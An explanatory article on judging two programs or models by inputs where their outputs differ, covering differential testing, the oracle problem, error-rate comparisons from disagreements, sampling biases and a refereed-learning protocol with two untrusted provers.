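# Judging Two Solutions by One Input on Which They Disagree

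## What a distinguishing input shows and what it leaves open

One way to compare two computer programs for the same problem is to find an input on which their outputs differ and judge that single case. The method comes from software testing, but it works for anything that turns inputs into outputs, including a trained model or a written procedure that a clerk follows. Any of these is a *solution* here if it gives an output for every allowed input. The *specification* states, formally or in plain language, which outputs are correct for each input.

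Comparing two solutions in full is usually impractical. Each may be many thousands of lines of code or a neural network that nobody can read, and there may be infinitely many possible inputs. A *distinguishing input* is an input on which the two solutions give different outputs. The input and those outputs form a *disputed instance*, which is often small enough to give to a *judge*, the person, program or model that decides which output is correct.

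The method matters for AI oversight because people now use much AI work that they cannot check directly. Ma and Eistv (2026) make this point in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* about non-experts who rely on AI-generated code. Someone who cannot read either of two programs may still be able to tell which of their outputs is right.

For example, the task might be to pay an amount with the fewest coins, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A *greedy* program always picks the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left to pay. For the amount 6, it pays 4 + 1 + 1, while a second program pays 3 + 3. So 6 is a distinguishing input, and a judge who knows the amount can compare the two payments without looking at either program.

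Suzuki and Miyashiro (2021), in *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins*, use this case to introduce the weakness of the greedy rule. They note that the rule finds the fewest coins at every amount for almost all real currencies, so a programmer who tested it only on real money would have good reason to trust it. Kozen and Zaks proved that the smallest amount at which the rule fails is greater than the third-smallest coin plus one and less than the sum of the two largest coins. For the coins 1, 3 and 4, that amount must be between 5 and 7, so the greedy program pays every amount up to 5 correctly and first fails at 6.

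### What may lie behind a disagreement

Anyone can show that two solutions differ on an input by running both and comparing the outputs. Interpreting the difference is harder because it can have several quite different causes.

The payment 3 + 3 does not show how the second program works. It could follow a crude rule, paying in threes as long as they fit and then in ones. This threes-first program disagrees with the greedy program at many amounts, and four small examples are enough to show the main possibilities.

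| Amount | Greedy program | Threes-first program | Fewest coins | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 | 2 | threes-first only |
| 7 | 4 + 3 | 3 + 3 + 1 | 2 | greedy only |
| 9 | 4 + 4 + 1 | 3 + 3 + 3 | 3 | both |
| 10 | 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 | 3 | neither |

At 10 the best payment is 4 + 3 + 3, and neither program finds it. A judge told to pick the right answer out of two will pick one anyway, so the instructions have to allow "neither" and, because of cases like 9, "both".

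Both programs are right at 9 because two different payments meet the specification. Such ties are common in problems that ask for a best answer. In an example from Suzuki and Miyashiro, the coins are 1, 4, 6 and 8, and one can pay 12 as 8 + 4 or 6 + 6.

A specification can also leave a point open because nobody thought about it. "Fewest coins" does not specify the order in which a program should list them. For the amount 7, one program may print "4, 3" and another "3, 4", and a tool that compares the printed text will report a difference. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, had the same problem with compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run. The C standard requires a compiler to report certain errors but does not specify the form of the message, so the messages of two compilers are hard to compare. McKeeman also had his test programs print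 only a few significant digits of decimal numbers, because he was not interested in rounding differences.

An input outside the allowed range is best discarded. The coin task covers only positive whole amounts, so the specification has no correct output for −2. If one program prints nothing on that input while the other runs forever, neither has violated the specification. The tie at 9 is similar, but a judge still has to check the answers there because a program that paid 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 would be wrong.

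The C language has many examples of both situations. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. The 1999 C standard lists 52 "unspecified" behaviours, where a compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. It also lists 191 "undefined" behaviours, such as letting a signed integer grow past its maximum, and a program that does any of these has no meaning. Compilers of the time treated (x + 1) > x as true but also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. These answers contradict each other, but the standard allows both because the overflow is undefined.

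Testers can deal with such inputs before or after the comparison. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and adds run-time checks, so that the finished program has a single meaning. McKeeman waited until two compilers disagreed, then regenerated the test with a check around every arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check failed.

### When a difference proves an error

A disagreement between two solutions proves that at least one is wrong only if the specification accepts a single output for that input. Let S(x) be the set of outputs that the specification accepts on an allowed input x, and let the two solutions output a and b, with a ≠ b. If S(x) has exactly one member, a and b cannot both be that member, so at least one is wrong, and possibly both are. If S(x) has two or more members, a and b may both belong to it, so the disagreement alone proves nothing about correctness.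 Ignoring the order of the coins, S(6) contains only 3 + 3, while S(9) contains 4 + 4 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 3. A disagreement at 6 therefore proves that at least one solution is wrong, though not which, whereas at 9 both outputs may be correct.

Yang and colleagues state that the rule applies only when the implementations are deterministic and follow the same specification, and the input is valid. They also compare results only within groups of machines that use the same integer sizes, because the C standard leaves those sizes to each implementation and a correct program may print different results on different machines.

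Determinism belongs on the list because a program that depends on chance or timing can give different results on the same input. *Chai* (2026), which describes an automated search for security flaws in cryptographic software, calls a differential "a disagreement among libraries, and only that". The system submits each input again to see whether the difference recurs. It then tries removing each alteration that went into the input, one at a time, keeping a removal only if the pattern of outcomes stays the same, and sorts what is left. Some of the differences turn out to be security bugs, while others come from ambiguities or have no consequence.

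These conditions are easy to overlook with AI-written programs. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write many programs from one request, run them all on the same inputs and select a program from the largest group that behaves alike. They state without qualification that when implementations of one specification differ on an input, at least one must contain a bug. That is true for a programming exercise with one right output per input, but a request in everyday language usually leaves more unspecified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) takes a more careful view of machine-written bug fixes, noting that two fixes may return different permissible outputs or differ on inputs that the requirement never mentioned. It cites the PatchDiff study as a model because that study followed its automatic comparison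 with manual inspection and kept a label for uncertain cases. This seems the safer practice for specifications in plain language.

When the conditions hold, a difference is strong evidence of a bug. In three years of testing with Csmith, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input. For example, a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

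### The oracle problem

Anyone can judge whether 1 is greater than 255, but most programs that Csmith generates are far longer. They output a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of the program's variables. Yang and colleagues could not predict that number without running the program, so they had to blame whichever compiler gave a different result from the majority.

Running a program on an input is easy, but knowing what it should output is often hard. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know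 except in the most trivial cases. Testers use imperfect oracles instead. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general no test oracle is both, and an oracle may have no answer for some inputs. When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program is for.

For some programs, the correct output is unknown because finding it is the program's purpose. Barr and colleagues cite Elaine Weyuker's description of such programs, which people would not have needed if they had already known the answer. The correct answer can also be hard to obtain when making change. The greedy program quickly produces a payment for any set of coins, but finding the fewest coins is NP-hard when the coin values are part of the input, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

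Smaller language models, at least, still write test inputs more reliably than they predict the correct outputs. *Nexus* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, wrote tests from descriptions of programming tasks, and people traced the cause of every faulty test. On HumanEval, a standard set of such tasks, 89 percent of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output and 11 percent had a bad input. Most of the other task sets gave similar proportions. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checked expected outputs directly, using only inputs on which all the available accepted programs ran and agreed. Two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters matched the agreed output in 28 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Much larger models would surely do better. The *Nexus* figures matter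 more here because they show that the difficulty is in the expected output.

### Differential testing

McKeeman and colleagues at the computer maker DIGITAL developed differential testing in the 1990s to deal with the oracle problem. He called evaluating the result of a test the "ugliest problem in testing". They generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers, and looked at the cases where the results differed or a compiler crashed. In usable software very few tests produce a difference, so a machine can run millions of tests and people need to examine only a handful.

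Before McKeeman, Davis and Weyuker had proposed checking a program against a *pseudo-oracle*, an independently written version whose output stands in for the right answer. McKeeman added large numbers of tests and a way to make each disagreement easier to judge. His system took a test of 500 or 600 lines and tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. It kept a change only if the test still reproduced the problem, and it stopped when no further simplification worked. This could take 10,000 or more compilations and typically left a program of a few lines.

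In McKeeman's project, a person still went through the shortened tests and decided which ones exposed a problem worth fixing. The results also show that a difference alone is weak evidence of which compiler is at fault. The project was meant to find bugs in DIGITAL's compilers, but most of the bugs it found were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether a distinguishing input exists, so *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) proposed a search guided by rules of thumb, and later methods also search. One, by He and colleagues, varies inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) has a language model propose inputs likely to separate two programs, and tells it not to predict either output. When there are many candidate programs, *Information-theoretic User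 Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) picks the input whose correct output is most uncertain given the candidates, and asks the user about it. Sometimes a distinguishing input is easy to see from the code. In an example from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), one program counts the values greater than or equal to a target and another counts only the greater ones, so any list that contains the target separates them.

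A distinguishing input leaves two questions open. The first is who or what can determine the correct answer for that input, since the judge may face the oracle problem there too. The second is what we can infer from the verdict about the two solutions on inputs nobody has judged, since a program can be right on one input and wrong on another, as the threes-first program is on 6 and 7.

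## From a verdict on one input to a verdict on two solutions

Suppose a judge correctly settles a disputed instance. What people can then conclude about the two solutions depends on what they already know about them, and on whether they need a solution that is never wrong or just the one that is wrong less often.

### When one verdict decides

One verdict is enough if someone promises that exactly one of the two solutions is right on every input. Once the judge finds one solution's output wrong, the other solution must be the correct one. For example, a company might keep two copies of a trusted program and learn that an intruder has altered one of them. The company can identify the intact copy by correctly judging a single input on which the copies differ. If a tie makes both outputs correct, the company needs another input, and if both are wrong, the promise was false. Selectors, which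 find the right answer on an input by querying two solutions, rely on the same promise.

In most comparisons, nobody can promise this. The loser's wrong output still proves that it isn't correct on every input, but one right answer from the winner doesn't show whether its other answers are right.

The two coin programs show how a single verdict can mislead. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the threes-first program pays 6 with the fewest coins and the greedy program does not. But of the amounts from 1 to 100, the greedy program pays 76 with the fewest coins and the threes-first program only five (1, 2, 3, 6 and 9). The only amount in that range that the threes-first program gets right and the greedy program gets wrong is 6. The verdict on 6 lets a shopkeeper who needs a program that is never wrong reject the greedy one and go on testing the other, but it would lead a shopkeeper who wants the program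 that is right more often to choose the wrong one.

### Comparing error rates

The error rate of a solution A, written err(A), is the probability that A is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the amounts that customers actually pay. Some of A's errors fall on inputs that B gets right and the rest on inputs that B gets wrong too. The same is true of B, so

err(A) = Pr[A wrong, B right] + Pr[A wrong, B wrong]

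err(B) = Pr[A right, B wrong] + Pr[A wrong, B wrong].

The last term is the same in both lines and disappears when we subtract:

err(A) − err(B) = Pr[A wrong, B right] − Pr[A right, B wrong].

If A and B give the same output on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so that input adds nothing to either term on the right. Only the *disagreement set*, all the inputs on which the two solutions differ, affects the difference. Within that set, inputs where neither is right, or where a tie makes both right, also add nothing. For the coin programs on the amounts from 1 to 100, only the greedy program is wrong at one amount, and only the threes-first program is wrong at 72 amounts. The difference is 71 percentage points, which matches the gap between their error rates of 24 and 95 percent.

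Now take two solutions that differ on 2 percent of inputs, with the following split.

| Outcome | Share of disagreements | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| B alone right | 60% | 1.2% |
| A alone right | 30% | 0.6% |
| Neither right | 10% | 0.2% |

A's error rate is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 percentage points higher than B's. But a judge who settles one randomly chosen disagreement will favour A, the worse solution, 30 percent of the time.

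Judging more disagreements makes a wrong ranking less likely. Score each one +1 if B alone is right, −1 if A alone is right and 0 if neither is. The expected score is g = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the tester ranks the solutions correctly if the average over n random disagreements is above zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. For scores between −1 and 1 it gives

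Pr[average ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−n·g²/2).

To bring this below 5 percent, n must be at least 2·ln(20)/0.09, or 67 after rounding up. Since the solutions disagree on one input in 50, the tester has to run both on about 3,350 random inputs to find 67 disagreements. Running the programs usually takes little compute, and the judge looks only at the 67 disagreements. The inequality is also conservative. A normal approximation gives about a 0.4 percent chance of a wrong ranking after 67 cases and suggests that around 30 cases would be enough to stay below 5 percent.

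The number of judgements depends on how lopsided the disagreements are. If B alone were right on 50 percent of them and A alone on 40, the same formula would require about 600 judgements. The rarity of disagreements affects only the number of runs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) similarly reports that the number of examples needed to rank two machine-learning models depends directly on the gap in their performance. It warns against fixing a sample size in advance to save money, since this often leads to the wrong conclusion. It also suggests treating two models as equivalent if they are within a small margin, such as 2 points, because the closest comparisons need the most examples and matter least.

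McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses the same idea. It counts only the cases that exactly one system got right and checks whether the split between the systems could come from tossing a fair coin. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, SAFE–AI was right and the plain language model wrong on 34 cases of delay and 40 of overdose. The reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally good, a split of 34 to 0 would have less than one chance in a billion. A second comparison, with a language model that had access to an ontology (a structured vocabulary of medical terms), found no cases that only one system got right, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

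### What the agreements leave open

Judging disagreements gives the difference between two error rates but not the rates themselves. In the example, A is wrong on at least 1.4 percent of all inputs and B on at least 0.8 percent. If both were also wrong wherever they agree, the rates would be 99.4 and 98.8 percent, but every verdict on a disagreement would be the same. Shared errors occur in practice. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, two language models agreed on 257 of 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 13 of the shared answers were wrong. A judge who looked only at the other 64 questions would miss those 13 errors.

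Calculating one solution's actual rate from the difference requires knowing the other's rate from elsewhere. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this approach to estimate the specificity of a new version of a neural network that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors for false alarms. Specificity here is the share of false alarms that the network correctly identifies as false. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts judged only those. The team took the old version's specificity of 72.7 percent from an earlier study, added the improvement seen in the 307 cases and arrived at 87.5 percent for the new version.

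They then had experts judge every recording in a separate set of 1,372. There the new network's specificity was 88.9 percent, close to the estimate, but the old network's was 81.4 percent, well above the figure they had assumed. If they had started from 81.4 percent, the same 307 verdicts would have put the new network at about 96 percent. Any error in the borrowed figure carries over directly to the estimate, so the improvement on those recordings is better supported than the final percentage.

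The cancellation also depends on counting every error equally. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample using F1, a common score for classifiers that look for positive cases. F1 is twice the number of positives found, divided by the number of real positives plus the number of positive predictions. In the example, two classifiers label ten items, four of which are really positive. Both label three items positive and four negative. On the other three, the first classifier predicts positive and the second negative. Only one of those three is really positive, so the second classifier is more accurate. If the remaining three positives are among the items both called negative, the F1 scores are 1/5 and 0, and the first classifier scores higher. If they are the items both called positive, the F1 scores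 are 4/5 and 6/7, and the second scores higher.

The same problem also arose in the main part of their study, which used 500 items per comparison. Judging all the disagreements left about a fifth of the F1 comparisons open, meaning either classifier could still be ahead by 0.01 or more. Judging some of the agreements as well usually solved the problem with modest extra effort. On average, about 75 judgements were enough to pick a classifier within 0.01 of the better one.

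Confidence can matter in the same way. Some classifiers answer only when they are sure enough, and a common way to score them penalises a confident error more than a hesitant one, so two classifiers can give identical answers and still get different scores. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Judging the disagreements settled all 108 under accuracy but none under a score of this kind.

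A third exception arises when the goal is to protect the group of users that a solution serves worst, as *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out. Suppose A's error rate is 2 points higher than B's in one group and 1 point lower in another. B is the better choice if the errors they share make the first group the worst served by both, and A is better if those errors make the second group the worst served. We can't determine which group it is from the disagreements alone, because they don't include the shared errors.

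### Chosen inputs and easy inputs

The calculation with 67 cases assumed a random sample of disagreements, but an advocate for one side will not choose at random. Someone selling the threes-first program would present the amount 6, and the judge would correctly rule for that program. This proves only that the program wins on at least one input. Letting the other side choose an input too does not help much, because the seller of the greedy program could present 7, and each program would then have one win, even though the greedy program wins at 72 amounts and loses at one.

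Automatic searches for distinguishing inputs have a similar effect unintentionally, since they favour inputs that reach unusual code or separate the solutions sharply. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) compares image classifiers on the pictures that best show their differences. This exposed weaknesses that ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed, but the method only ranks classifiers against each other and cannot measure how good any of them is. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa and Rinard, 2021) addresses a related problem, giving conditions under which a search will find a hidden program from enough examples. The results assume that inputs are chosen independently of the hidden program, and with some sources of inputs no number of examples is enough.

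A tester can favour some inputs and still get a fair estimate if the probability of picking each input is known. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, draws more test cases from where two models differ and then weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input in normal use and q(x) is the probability that the tester picks it. An input that is ten times as likely to be in the test as in normal use gets a weight of one tenth. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced the labelling needed to identify the better model by 70 to 90 percent, and sampling at random from the disagreements did almost as well. An advocate's example can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows the probability with which the advocate would have picked it.

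Using only the inputs that are easy to judge causes a different bias. Suppose that half of the disagreements in the worked example are easy. On the easy half, A alone is right 50 percent of the time and B alone 40 percent. On the hard half, A alone is right 10 percent of the time and B alone 80 percent. The overall split is still 30 to 60, but a tester who skips the hard cases will rank A first, and judging more easy cases will only make the tester surer of the wrong answer. The tester should instead report that the true difference could be anything from 1.1 points in A's favour to 0.9 points in B's, because half of the disagreements were not judged.

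Medical researchers call this kind of problem partial verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with an invasive procedure, which they are more likely to perform on people whose first test was positive. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out people who did not have the procedure makes the first test look better at finding disease than it is and worse at recognising healthy people. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a case where selection may favour hard inputs instead. Surgery gives the firmest evidence about a thyroid nodule, and the nodules that surgeons remove may include more of the difficult or malignant ones. Results from those patients do not carry over to people who have just found a lump.

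Even a fair random sample can miss the most harmful errors. Suppose that in one disagreement out of a thousand, B alone is wrong and does a thousand times the usual harm. Counting only the errors that one solution makes and the other doesn't, A does 600 units of harm over 1,000 disagreements and B does 299 + 1,000 = 1,299, so B is more dangerous even though it is wrong less often. A random sample of 67 disagreements has only about a 6 percent chance of including such a case. The difference in harm still comes from the disagreements, since identical outputs do identical harm, but a tester has to search for the rare cases deliberately or know in advance where they are likely to be.

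### Refereed learning

Random sampling also becomes impractical when disagreements are very rare. If two models differ on one input in a billion, a tester has to run both about a billion times to find one case. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) show how a tester with few resources can compare such models with the help of two powerful but untrusted parties. Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

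The tester, called the learner, deals with two *provers*, which may be people, companies or programs. The learner assumes that at least one prover is honest, that is, follows the agreed procedure, but does not know which. Refereed delegation, an older method for checking outsourced computations, makes the same assumption. The assumption applies only to the provers, so both models may still be wrong on many inputs.

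Each input is a string of d bits, and the *ground truth* is a function that gives the correct output for each. In the basic version, every error counts equally, which Canetti and colleagues call zero-one loss. With probability at least 1 − β, the learner must choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. This is a strict standard when errors are rare. If the better model errs on one input in a million and ε is 0.1, the chosen model may err on at most 1.1 in a million. If either model makes no errors, the learner must choose one that makes none.

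**Adding up over all inputs.** The first tool, the certifiable sum, lets the learner find a total over all 2^d inputs without going through them. Suppose the models differ on three of the eight three-bit inputs (001, 100 and 110), but a dishonest prover P claims that they differ on four. The learner proceeds as follows.

1. P must divide the total between the inputs that start with 0 and those that start with 1. P claims 1 and 3. The learner checks that these add up to 4.
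2. The other prover, Q, names a half with a false count. Q names the inputs that start with 1, where the true count is 2.
3. P must divide the 3 in turn and claims 1 for the inputs that start with 10 and 2 for those that start with 11. Q names the second group, where the true count is 1.
4. P claims one disagreement at 110 and one at 111. Q names 111.
5. The learner runs both models on 111, finds that they agree and rejects P's total.

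A false total cannot be the sum of two true halves, so an honest opponent can always trace the error to a single input. If P's total is true and P is honest, all of P's smaller claims are true, and the last check succeeds whatever Q does. The provers then swap roles, and the learner keeps the total that passes. Each extra bit doubles the number of inputs but adds only one round, so 100-bit inputs take 100 rounds for each prover.

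**Drawing a fair sample.** The learner needs random disagreements, but the provers might prefer to supply convenient ones. Suppose the disagreements lie in a fixed order along a line, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The learner picks a random point and asks the provers which input lies there. To check the answer, the learner uses a certifiable sum to find the total length before that input. Only one input fits each point, and the learner picked the point, so a dishonest prover cannot influence the sample. In the small example with equal probabilities, the learner might ask for the second disagreement, receive the input 100 and confirm that exactly one disagreement comes before it. The method works however sparse the disagreements are.

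**Choosing a model.** The learner compares the models with the ground truth on the sampled disagreements and picks the one with fewer errors. The sample can be small because of the identity for error rates. Suppose A errs more than 1 + ε times as often as B, and let g again be the share of disagreements on which B alone is right minus the share on which A alone is right. Then g exceeds ε/(2 + ε), however rare the disagreements are. If A errs more than twice as often as B (ε = 1), g is above 1/3, and 54 fairly drawn disagreements are enough, by the earlier formula, to bring the risk of a wrong ranking below 5 percent. For ε = 0.1, about 2,600 are needed.

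The published proof assumes that exactly one model is right on each disagreement, which is true if there are only two possible outputs. With more outputs, both models can be wrong, but the bound on g still holds. B's error rate is at least the share of all inputs on which the models differ and B is wrong. A's error rate must exceed B's by more than ε times that share, and working through the shares gives the same bound, ε/(2 + ε).

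**Using the ground truth once.** So far the learner has to look up the correct output for every sampled input. If the provers also have access to the ground truth, the learner can ask them instead. When both give the same answer, it must be right, because one of them is honest. The first time they differ, the learner looks up the correct answer and from then on relies on the prover that gave it. The comparison therefore needs at most one query to the ground truth. As with the verdict on the two copies of a trusted program, this works because one of the two is promised to be right every time.

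### Errors of different sizes

When some errors are worse than others, a plain sample of disagreements may miss one enormous error that outweighs all the rest. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample an input more often the further apart the two outputs are. They measure distance with a metric, so going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This means that if the outputs of A and B are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the correct output. For each sampled input, the learner calculates each model's share of their combined error, then picks the model with the smaller average share.

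The guarantee is weaker here. The chosen model's average error is at most 3 + ε times the better model's. To see why, suppose that A's average error is more than 3 + ε times B's. The average distance between their outputs is at least the difference between their average errors, so it is more than 2 + ε times B's average error. B's average share of the combined error is at most B's average error divided by that distance, so it is below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than half. When the errors are closer than a factor of three, the learner may pick the worse model. The method helps with rare, harmful errors only if the metric reflects the harm.

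### What the method requires

Canetti and colleagues prove that the learner must be able both to ask for the correct output on any input it chooses and to look up how likely each input is. Suppose two models differ on a single input, which occurs with probability η, and one of them is entirely correct. A dishonest prover can act exactly as an honest one would if the other model were correct. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart without seeing the correct output for that input. If it can only collect random examples, it needs on the order of 1/η of them to guarantee an error rate within η of the better model's. The same bound applies to a learner that can ask for correct outputs but knows the distribution only through samples.

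The provers do most of the computation. In general they need time exponential in d, because they have to find the disagreement set. If A outputs 1 on a single secret input and B on a different one, and both output 0 everywhere else, anyone who can only run the models has to try a large fraction of the 2^d inputs to find where they differ.

Reading the code of the models does not remove the difficulty. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a certain kind of logical formula makes the formula true. Computer scientists generally believe that this takes exponential time in the worst case. Given such a formula, let model A output "true" when the formula holds and its first variable is true, and let model B output "true" when the formula holds and its first variable is false. One of the two is then picked at random as the ground truth. If no assignment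 satisfies the formula, both models always output "false", and the learner can only guess which one was picked. If some assignment does, the models differ and one has no errors. The learner must usually choose that one, because its error may be at most a fixed multiple of the better model's error, which is zero. Repeating this a few times therefore shows whether the formula can be satisfied, so the learner and the provers together must do about as much work as it takes to solve 3-SAT.

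The work can be manageable when the models have special structure. For example, if each model depends on only j of the input bits and everyone knows which ones, the provers need to try only about 2^(2j) combinations. When j is close to the logarithm of d, that number grows no faster than a power of d.

The provers can also avoid the exponential search if the learner accepts an extra error of η beyond the factor 1 + ε. The learner then draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η random inputs, keeps some on which the models differ, and asks the provers for about 1 + 1/ε² correct outputs. This procedure resembles the worked example with 3,350 runs and 67 judgements, except that the provers supply the answers and the learner checks at most one. An earlier method with a single prover required the learner to obtain about 1/η correct outputs on its own.

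Canetti and colleagues suggest that two provers with opposite interests may work as well as one known to be honest, and they cite a related protocol for outsourced computation that is already used commercially with competing parties. Competition gives each prover a reason to expose the other's errors, but "honest" in the proofs also means correct about the ground truth. If both provers were mistaken about the same protein in the same way, they would report the same wrong result, so the learner would see no dispute and have no reason to run the experiment.

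## Settling the instance with a reference answer

The protein experiment is a *reference oracle*, a trusted source of the correct output for a given input. Such sources are often too slow or costly to use on every input, but a judge needs the correct output only for the one disputed input.

Reference answers for programs are usually easier to get than ones that require an electron microscope. A program that tries every possibility can find the best answer in a small case, and a simple, slow program can check a complicated, fast one. A long-trusted earlier release can serve as the reference for any behavior that the new release was not meant to change.

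Simple, slow programs are useful because they are easier to get right. *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference with a version of ChatGPT from that year. On 35 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, the model succeeded 88.5 percent of the time when asked to try every possibility and ignore speed, but only 41.2 percent when asked for a fast program. On harder contest problems, the figures were 72 and 7.9 percent. Current models are much better at writing fast programs, but a short exhaustive search is still easier for a person to check.

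### Shrinking the input

Suppose two programs disagree about how to pay 102 with the fewest coins worth 1, 3 and 4. The greedy program uses twenty-five 4s and two 1s, which is 27 coins. The other uses twenty-four 4s and two 3s, which is 26. Counting the coins shows that the greedy program is wrong, but it doesn't show that 26 is the fewest possible.

The reference is a program that goes through every sequence of coins adding up to the amount and keeps the shortest. For an amount of 102, there are more than 10²¹ sequences, and checking them at a billion per second would take over 30,000 years. The judge can still use the reference on a smaller amount.

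1. Reduce the amount until the reference can handle it.
2. Run both programs on the smaller amount to confirm that they still disagree. At 5 both pay 4 + 1, so that is too small. At 6 they pay 4 + 1 + 1 and 3 + 3.
3. Run the reference. There are only nine sequences for 6, and the shortest is 3 + 3.
4. Compare. The second program's payment is as short as the reference's and the greedy program's is longer.

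McKeeman's method of shortening test programs automates the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues avoided the need for shrinking by limiting the length of each input variable to 10. They also skipped any case that took the reference too long.

To allow for ties like the one at 9, the judge should compare the number of coins in step 4, not the coins themselves. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built tests for thousands of contest problems and found that 25.4 percent of the problems needed a special rule for comparing outputs, for example because the order of the items didn't matter.

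The verdict covers only the smaller input. The second program could be right at 6 and wrong at 102. The greedy program makes the same mistake at both amounts, using a 4 and two 1s where it should have used two 3s. Without an explanation like that, the judge has settled only the disagreement at 6, not the original one at 102.

A disputed input is harder to shrink when the reference answer comes from a laboratory, because a piece of a protein may not behave like the whole. Experimenters can instead look for a disputed protein that is easy to make. They also need a disagreement larger than the measurement error. If two models predict that a protein melts at 61 and 63 degrees, and the instrument is accurate to within 3 degrees, a reading of 62 fits both predictions. If the predictions were 61 and 75 degrees, no reading could fit both.

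### Disagreements that appear only on large inputs

Some disagreements disappear as the input shrinks, before it is small enough to work out a reference answer. A program that stores a total as a 32-bit signed integer is correct up to 2,147,483,647 and wrong above that, so no small input will make it disagree with a program that uses larger integers.

Speed can cause the same difficulty. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN*, the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but needs about 20 billion steps on a chain of 200,000 nodes. If the specification includes a time limit, the program will exceed it only on a large and unusually deep tree. A slow reference can't handle that tree either, but a judge can sometimes find a large input with a known answer. For example, if every link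 in a chain of n nodes has length 1, the total is n(n − 1)/2.

The references in *ALGO* were right on 88.5 percent of the LeetCode problems, but their verdicts on other programs matched the official judge's only 75 percent of the time, possibly because the inputs were small.

Results for database queries are more encouraging. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searched for small databases on which two queries return different results. Allowing two rows per table instead of one revealed many more differences, but allowing more than three added little. Still, some differences appear only in larger tables. For example, a query for the ten highest values and a query for the eleven highest return the same result on any table with ten rows or fewer.

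### Asking a third program

When no reference can handle the input, testers often use another implementation as a pseudo-oracle, or take a vote among several. Suppose A and B disagree, and a third program, C, gives the same output as A. Suppose also that each program is right on 80 percent of inputs, and that B's errors are independent of the others'. How strongly C's output supports A's then depends on how often A and C make the same mistakes.

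| Situation | A and C right, B wrong | A and C share a wrong answer, B differs | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible outputs, independent errors | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.80 |
| Many possible outputs, wrong answers coincide one time in ten | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.004 | 0.97 |
| Two possible outputs, C always copies A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.50 |

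With two possible outputs, such as yes and no, any two programs that are wrong must agree. C's vote for A then only cancels out B's vote, and A is as likely to be right as it was before the comparison with B. With many possible outputs, two wrong programs will usually give different answers, so C's agreement with A is much stronger evidence, though it adds nothing if C is a copy of A. The factor 0.98 in the table is the chance that B is right or gives a different wrong answer.

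Suppose exactly one of A and B is right, and they are equally reliable. Let r be the probability that C gives A's output when A is right, and c the probability that it does so when A is wrong. If C agrees with A, the odds that A is right are r to c. These odds are 4 to 1, 40 to 1 and 1 to 1 in the table's three situations. The 40 to 1 odds are slightly better than a probability of 0.97 because this calculation leaves out cases where both A and B are wrong. An accurate third program is therefore of little use if it tends to repeat A's mistakes.

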